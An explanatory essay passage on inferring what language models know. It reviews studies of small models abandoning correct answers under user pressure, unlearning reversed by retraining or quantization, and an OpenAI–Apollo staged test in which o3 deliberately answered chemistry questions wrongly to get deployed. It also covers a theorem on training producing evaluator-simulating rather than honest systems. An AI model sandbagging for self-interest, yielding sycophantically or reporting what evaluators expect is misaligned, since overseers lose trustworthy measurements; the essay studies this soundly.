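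The correct answer in the last row is also misleading, but only because the user supplied it. An open question that names no club avoids this.

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, took the objection further by imagining "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They still admit to being in pain, in a pleasant voice. He then imagined that, after living this way for long enough, they suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. They know they are in pain, but nothing they say or do shows it. Putnam concluded that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, even with "normally" or "probably" added.

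If knowledge, like pain, can exist without showing in behaviour, no set of wrong answers can prove that a model lacks a fact. Putnam thought we could still investigate people who hide their pain by examining their brains. But he thought an electrical pattern that accompanies pain in ordinary people would not be enough evidence, because these people might be different. Better evidence would be a signal that a simple scheme decoded into coherent sentences about their pain, since that would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Similarly, a probe that researchers train on models that are trying to answer may not work on a model that is withholding answers.

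A model can withhold an answer it has, but it can't produce an answer it lacks just by trying. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a similar asymmetry in intelligence. An intelligent system can act stupidly, but a system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would, it seems, have to be intelligent. Block offers his lookup machine as a counterexample to that last step. Pain lacks this asymmetry, since a person can pretend either to be in pain or not to be.

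Block also distinguishes a disposition from a capacity. A disposition links an input to an output, while a capacity links an input and an internal state to an output:

$$\text{disposition: } i \rightarrow o \qquad\qquad \text{capacity: } s \text{ and } i \rightarrow o$$

Here $i$ could be the Oasis question, $o$ the answer "the Boardwalk", and $s$ the state of trying to answer correctly. To find out whether a model has a fact, a tester needs to know about the capacity, but observes only $i$ and $o$.

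### Four turns of pressure

The most common way for a model to abandon a correct answer is to give in to a user who disputes it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens afterwards. They used 1,500 factual questions and kept a question for a given model only if the model answered both the original and a paraphrase correctly. A simulated user then proposed a false answer of the same type in up to four messages, each added to the same conversation. For Oasis, they might go like this:

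| Message | Kind of pressure | What the user claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contradiction | The Boardwalk is wrong, and the answer is the Haçienda |
| 2 | Confident assertion | The user is certain that it was the Haçienda |
| 3 | Insistence | The model is still wrong and should give its final answer |
| 4 | Authority | A trusted reference confirms the Haçienda |

The researchers stopped the pressure as soon as the model explicitly gave the false answer, which they call collapse. Declining to answer or making a different mistake did not count. They saved the conversation at the point of collapse and continued it in separate copies, so that one follow-up question could not affect another. In one copy, they told the model to set aside the user's claims and answer again from its own knowledge. They also asked the question in a fresh conversation.

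They ran the full test on eight small open models. The last two columns give shares of the questions on which the model had collapsed:

| Model | Questions kept | Collapsed | Correct in the same conversation | Correct in a fresh one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
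| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 22 | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

In total, the models abandoned a right answer 1,010 times. When asked again, they gave the right answer in 55% of these cases in the same conversation and in 91% in a new one. Llama 3.2 3B and the 7B DeepSeek model abandoned right answers about equally often, but when asked again in the same conversation, DeepSeek always returned to the right answer and Llama almost never did. Measuring only how often models give in would have missed this difference.

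Some of the failures in fresh conversations came from the grading. The 7B DeepSeek model failed eight times, but three of those times it gave the right answer in a full sentence, and the grader accepted only short answers.

### Removing the trigger

To find out what kept the false answer in place, Dutta and colleagues edited the saved conversations and then asked the question again, always in the same words. They did this for 126 collapses in five Qwen and Llama models. The trigger is the user's last message before the model gave the false answer:

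| What came before the final question | Correct, all five models | Correct, Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole conversation | 54.0% | 7 of 46 |
| Trigger replaced with neutral text, false answer kept | 61.9% | 9 of 46 |
| Trigger and false answer both removed | 76.2% | 20 of 46 |
| All pressure removed | 75.4% | 23 of 46 |
| Nothing | 90.5% | 42 of 46 |

Replacing the trigger helped much less than removing it together with the model's reply. This suggests that the model's own false answer causes much of the problem, although the edits also changed the length of the conversation.

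Llama was right only half the time when all the pressure was gone, which is odd because the conversation then contained just the question and Llama's correct answer. The instructions may explain this, since the final question included an instruction to disregard any earlier claims, and the only one left was Llama's own correct answer. In a later rerun of this condition, Llama got 32 of 46 right and gave the false answer only once, so most of its failures were not returns to the falsehood.

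That rerun used more carefully matched requests, and Llama's score with the whole conversation rose from 7 to 16 of 46. It scored 42 when a neutral exchange replaced the pressure. The difference between 16 and 42 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were small and did not. The persistent loss of the right answer was therefore found mainly in Llama.

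A model that does not return to the right answer may not have accepted the false one. With the whole conversation in place, the five models failed to give the right answer in 58 of the 126 cases. They repeated the false answer in 20 of these, declined or hedged in 36, and gave a different answer in two.

Larger models resisted much better. Six models from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, collapsed on only 4 to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly. After these 87 collapses, the models then gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh one, so starting a new conversation didn't help. The wording of the pressure also matters. When the researchers tried 12 other ways of contradicting three of the small models in a single message, the average collapse rate was 13 to 29 percentage points lower than with their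 standard message.

### Whether a model that gives way still knows

The model's recovery in fresh conversations does not show whether it knew the fact during the argument. A conversation does not change a model's parameters, and a fresh one contains no trace of the pressure, so the researchers were asking almost the same question that the model had already answered correctly. Its success shows only that the fact was still encoded, which there was no reason to doubt.

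Nozick's adherence condition seems to count against the model. A model that drops the Boardwalk as its answer as soon as a user objects resembles the person in Harman's story who missed the official denial. But Nozick also holds the method fixed. If the model's method is to answer from its training, and it switches under pressure to taking the user's word, then the new answer doesn't count. As before, whether the model meets the condition depends on how we describe its method.

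Another experiment suggests that the models mostly followed the user's claim, whether or not the evidence supported it. The researchers corrected three of the small models after they had collapsed. When the user asserted the true answer without evidence, the models gave it in 108 of 115 cases. When the user asserted a false answer but included a verified passage that contradicted it, they gave the true answer in only 24 of 115. If a model agrees with whatever the user says, its agreement is weak evidence of which answer it had beforehand.

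When Llama 3.2 3B gave in to the user, its output probabilities also strongly favoured a false answer. For 41 such collapses, the researchers compared the log probability per token of the correct answer with that of the false ones. The correct answer led by 3.70 before the pressure and trailed by 4.16 at the moment of collapse. When they asked again in the same conversation, it led by 1.07, and in a fresh conversation by 3.50. Across two models, 123 of 124 false answers given under pressure came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so stated confidence did not help identify them.

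The best description may differ between models. The 7B DeepSeek model behaves like a person who concedes a point to end an argument but gives their own view again when asked for it. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like someone who has lost track of what they thought, and on Schwitzgebel's account there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes the fact during that conversation.

A model should be able to change its answer, because users are sometimes right. The researchers tried asking the question again in two fresh conversations whenever the model changed its answer, and keeping the result only if the two answers agreed. This eliminated the false answers that had persisted (2 of 200), but it also cut the model's acceptance of genuine corrections from 163 of 200 to none. Testers should therefore use a fresh conversation to judge whether a model knows a fact, and report separately how well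 its answer withstands pressure.

### Unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model, for example because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Machine unlearning is further training intended to do this without retraining the model from scratch. It is usually judged by behaviour, and counts as a success if the model no longer answers questions about the fact. But a model trained to stop giving an answer may still have the fact in its parameters, much as Putnam's super-spartans feel pain without showing it.

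Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only suppresses them. They retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have unlearned, then asked it about the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. If unlearning had erased the facts, the model should still have failed. Instead, it recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, so most of the answers must still have been in its weights.

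Putnam used the same reasoning about his super-spartans. He imagined one who converts to our customs and starts to show pain, but reports that the pain is no worse than before. The conversion changes only what the person is willing to show, so it reveals pain that was already there.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, brought facts back by an even simpler method, quantization. This stores each of a model's parameters with less precision, usually to save memory. After unlearning by methods designed to preserve their other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the parameters to four bits raised this to 83%. Rounding cannot add facts to a model. Unlearning had probably moved the parameters so little that rounding often gave them the same values as it would have without unlearning.

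These results concern particular unlearning methods, and others may remove more knowledge. But they show that a model can fail nearly every question about a fact it still encodes. Failure after unlearning is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks the fact than the same failure in a model that hasn't been trained to withhold answers.

### Answering below ability

Developers can also train a model to answer worse than it is able to, and a model can start doing so without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports a case from a staged test. OpenAI's o3 model read that models which did too well in chemistry would not be deployed. It then deliberately answered some chemistry questions incorrectly, and in its reasoning it gave the wish to be deployed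 as the reason.

The setting was artificial, and the case does not show how often models do this in ordinary use. Most closed-book questions give a model no reason to withhold the answer. But when a test has consequences for the model, a low score may reflect withheld answers, so it would be risky to treat that score as proof that a dangerous ability is absent.

### The impossibility of a guarantee

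If developers could be certain that training had made a model honest, they could ask it what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods cannot provide this certainty. The problem, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021, is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs even about things its developers can't check. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking, so latent knowledge is different from hidden knowledge in the sense used earlier.

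The proof distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the answer that the system itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the quantity in question and $x$ is what the system observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_{\text{system}}(Y = y \mid x) \;\ge\; P_{\text{system}}(Y = \hat y \mid x) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat y$$

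A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and rules a player offside is honest but not truthful. Honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system with enough ability and information, which suggests that developers could train a system to be honest by rewarding correct answers.

The difficulty is that developers can reward only the answers they think are correct. A system could therefore learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief. Friedl and colleagues call this an evaluation simulator. Here is an invented case in which the evaluator is right about every band in training but wrongly thinks that the Clash first played at the 100 Club in London:

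| Question | Evaluator's belief | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oasis, in training | The Boardwalk | The Boardwalk | The Boardwalk |
| The Smiths, in training | The Ritz | The Ritz | The Ritz |
| The Clash, after training | The 100 Club | The Black Swan | The 100 Club |

The two models give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward, so the feedback does not select for the honest one. The main theorem generalises this to evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce the simulator. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In that case, every system that does as well as possible in training is a simulator, because an honest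 system would earn less reward.

The proofs assume that the questions ask only for the value of some quantity, that the system and its developers divide the world into the same quantities, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. They define a capable system as one that acts optimally under every change of circumstances the theorem covers. The companion theorem also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. Real models meet these conditions only roughly, if at all. But several of the assumptions make the developers' task easier, so relaxing them would probably not restore the guarantee.

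The main theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest system, but it gives no probability, so training could still produce honest models most of the time. The theorem also does not apply to methods that favour honest systems for some reason other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to provide feedback during training. Random mistakes by the evaluator are less harmful than predictable ones, because a system can't learn to imitate random ones and may still do best by being honest.

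The result matters for testing as well as training. A tester with the wrong answer for the Clash will mark the honest model wrong and the simulator right. Even a perfect answer key will not help the tester tell the two models apart if the simulator expects the tester to know the answers.

### What a pass and a failure show

Withholding affects the two possible results of a test very differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to have a fact or to lack it. If it has the fact and tries to answer, it passes 90% of the time. If it has the fact but does not try, it always fails. If it lacks the fact, it passes 5% of the time by luck. The conclusions then depend on how likely a model that has the fact is to try:

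| Chance that it tries | Probability that it has the fact after a pass | Probability that it lacks the fact after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 63% |

Even when a model tries only half the time, a pass is still strong evidence that it has the fact, provided the test has excluded habits and other cues. A failure, however, is only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A tester therefore needs some reason to think the model was trying before concluding that it doesn't know.

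One failed question is not enough to tell whether a model lacks the answer or has withheld or abandoned it. The tester can ask again in a fresh conversation, without suggesting an answer, and include other questions of similar difficulty. If a model correctly names the first venues of many equally obscure bands but gets one band wrong under every wording, it probably lacks that fact. If it fails on a whole subject while doing well on neighbouring ones, its training may have left the subject out, or it may have learned not to answer. The tester cannot tell which from the score alone.
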